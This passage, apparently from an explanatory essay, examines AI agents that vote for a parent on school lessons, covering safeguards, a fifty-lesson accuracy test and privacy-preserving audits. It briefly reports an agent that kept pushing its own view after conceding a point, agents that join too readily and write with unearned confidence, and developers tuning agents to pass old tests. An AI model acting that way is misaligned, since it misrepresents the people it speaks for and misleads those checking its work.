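The agent's rewrites didn't always help. One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. In three of the 12 exchanges, the user saved no rewrite.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Designers could give Marta more protection than an edit button. The table lists five safeguards and what Habermolt and the workshops reveal about each.

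| Safeguard | What it would do for Marta | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | Her agent doesn't vote on the history of a war if her profile says nothing relevant | Habermolt uses it, but Low and colleagues didn't measure how often agents judged correctly |
| Asking first | It contacts her before a vote that matters | Opinions on Habermolt varied more after an interview on the topic, which is indirect evidence that asking helps |
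| Showing reasons | She sees that a rule about screens decided the vote | Sim and colleagues tried it, and in nine cases the person adopted the agent's choice |
| Expiry dates | Her rule lapses after a year unless she renews it | Neither study tested it |
| Appeal and withdrawal | She can contest a vote or take it back | Habermolt lets users edit or withdraw opinions, but few have revised one; neither study tested an appeal to a person |

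Abstaining depends on the agent detecting when it has too little information about the user. Habermolt's agents were instructed to join a deliberation only if they had enough, and to say they had no clear position if the user's profile didn't indicate one. The opinions they wrote from memory were still very similar, so they may have joined too readily. Earp and colleagues note that language models write with the same confidence whether or not a claim is well founded, so a school shouldn't rely on an agent's tone to tell when the agent is guessing.

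Habermolt's weekly email has a related weakness. A language model chooses which action to show by comparing each one with the agent's memory of the user and estimating how likely it is to misrepresent them. This can catch an agent that ignored its memory, but not one whose memory is wrong or incomplete. The model would probably not flag Marta's vote against the rainfall project, because the vote agrees with her rule about screens. The email should sometimes include a vote chosen at random.

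Asking Marta first takes up her attention, so the agent has to choose when to ask. A question seems worthwhile when a decision is hard to reverse, sets a pattern for many later lessons or raises a subject she has never mentioned, none of which applies to choosing Tuesday's fractions.

Several workshop participants said that age and family responsibilities affect how people weigh pain and cost, which is a reason to put expiry dates on medical instructions. A rule about a twelve-year-old would need to expire even sooner. But if it lapsed without warning, Marta might think it was still protecting Leo. The agent should warn her before the rule expires and, if she doesn't answer, stop voting on that subject and tell her it has stopped.

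When a Habermolt user edits an opinion, the platform recalculates the group's statement. But a school can't take back a lesson Leo had on Thursday, so for the few votes that matter, Marta needs a day or two to object before the decision takes effect.

### Testing an agent on fifty lessons

Marta could test the agent before letting it vote. The school would pick 50 lessons at random from the kind the agent will vote on, leaving out any it has seen her judge. She would approve or reject each one before seeing the agent's votes or reasons, so that it couldn't persuade her. Suppose the agent's votes match hers on 45 of the 50 lessons.

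That is 90%, but another 50 lessons might give a different score. For a match rate p in n cases, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, this is a 95% interval. For 45 matches out of 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%, so in a year with 1,000 votes the agent might get between about 40 and 210 wrong. A test with 180 matches out of 200 lessons would narrow the range to between 85% and 93%, but few parents would finish a test that long.

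The score also hides which lessons the agent got wrong. Suppose Marta says that ten of the 50 matter a lot to her.

| Agent | Matches on the 40 ordinary lessons | Matches on the 10 that matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses spread evenly | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Misses only lessons that matter | 40 | 5 | 45 |

The agent in the bottom row does no better than a coin toss on the lessons Marta cares about. An agent could get the same overall score without knowing anything about her. If she approved 45 of the lessons and rejected five, an agent that approved everything would also score 45 but miss all five of her objections. The school should therefore report separately how the agent did on her rejections and on the lessons she marked as important. Ten such lessons are too few to measure this well, since five matches out of ten are compatible with a long-run rate of 24% to 76%, so it would be better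 to include more of them in the test.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so Marta could judge some of the lessons again two weeks later to see how consistent she is. The test result also goes out of date. One workshop participant said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested the agent. The school should use new lessons for each test. If a developer had adjusted the agent to fix its five misses, its score on the old lessons wouldn't show how well it handles new ones.

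Passing the exam wouldn't by itself authorise the agent, in Pitkin's sense, to speak for Marta. She might see that it scored 45 out of 50 and let it vote on homework but not on religion. Another parent whose agent got the same score might refuse to let it vote at all, and the school shouldn't use the score to overrule him.

### Checking votes without exposing families

To tell whether a vote was faithful, someone has to compare it with what the parent thinks. But the Advisory Governance Layer is designed to hide families' rules from the school. A teacher who could read Marta's profile would learn about her faith, and other profiles might reveal a divorce, a debt or a child's illness.

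Participants in the medical workshops raised the same concern. One feared that hackers would get his personal information, and another said his trust depended on who ran and owned the agent. Earp and colleagues suggest running the model on a local computer so that personal data need not go to anyone else. This protects Marta well, but the school then can't inspect her profile when something goes wrong.

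Showing an agent's reasons creates the same conflict. If Ruth learned why Marta's agent had rejected the rainfall project, she could quickly point out that it had misread the rule, but learning why it had rejected the debate about God would tell her what the family believes. Marta should always see the reason for her agent's vote, and could choose to share it with Ruth for one lesson without opening the rest of her profile. Even if Marta shares nothing, Ruth will soon guess the rule if the agent rejects every lesson that questions religion.

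The fifty-lesson test could run on Marta's phone and send the school only two numbers, her overall match rate and her match rate on lessons that matter to her. Combining these numbers across 300 families would show whether the system worked in general and reveal little about any one family. The school would still have to trust the software that calculated the rates. An independent auditor could examine that software and also compare votes with profiles for a random sample of consenting families.

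The families who agreed to the audit might not be typical. Parents with unusual beliefs have good reason to refuse an auditor, especially one the school has hired, and models tend to be least accurate about people like them. If they all refuse, the audit will make the agents seem more accurate than they are, so the auditor should at least report how many families refused.
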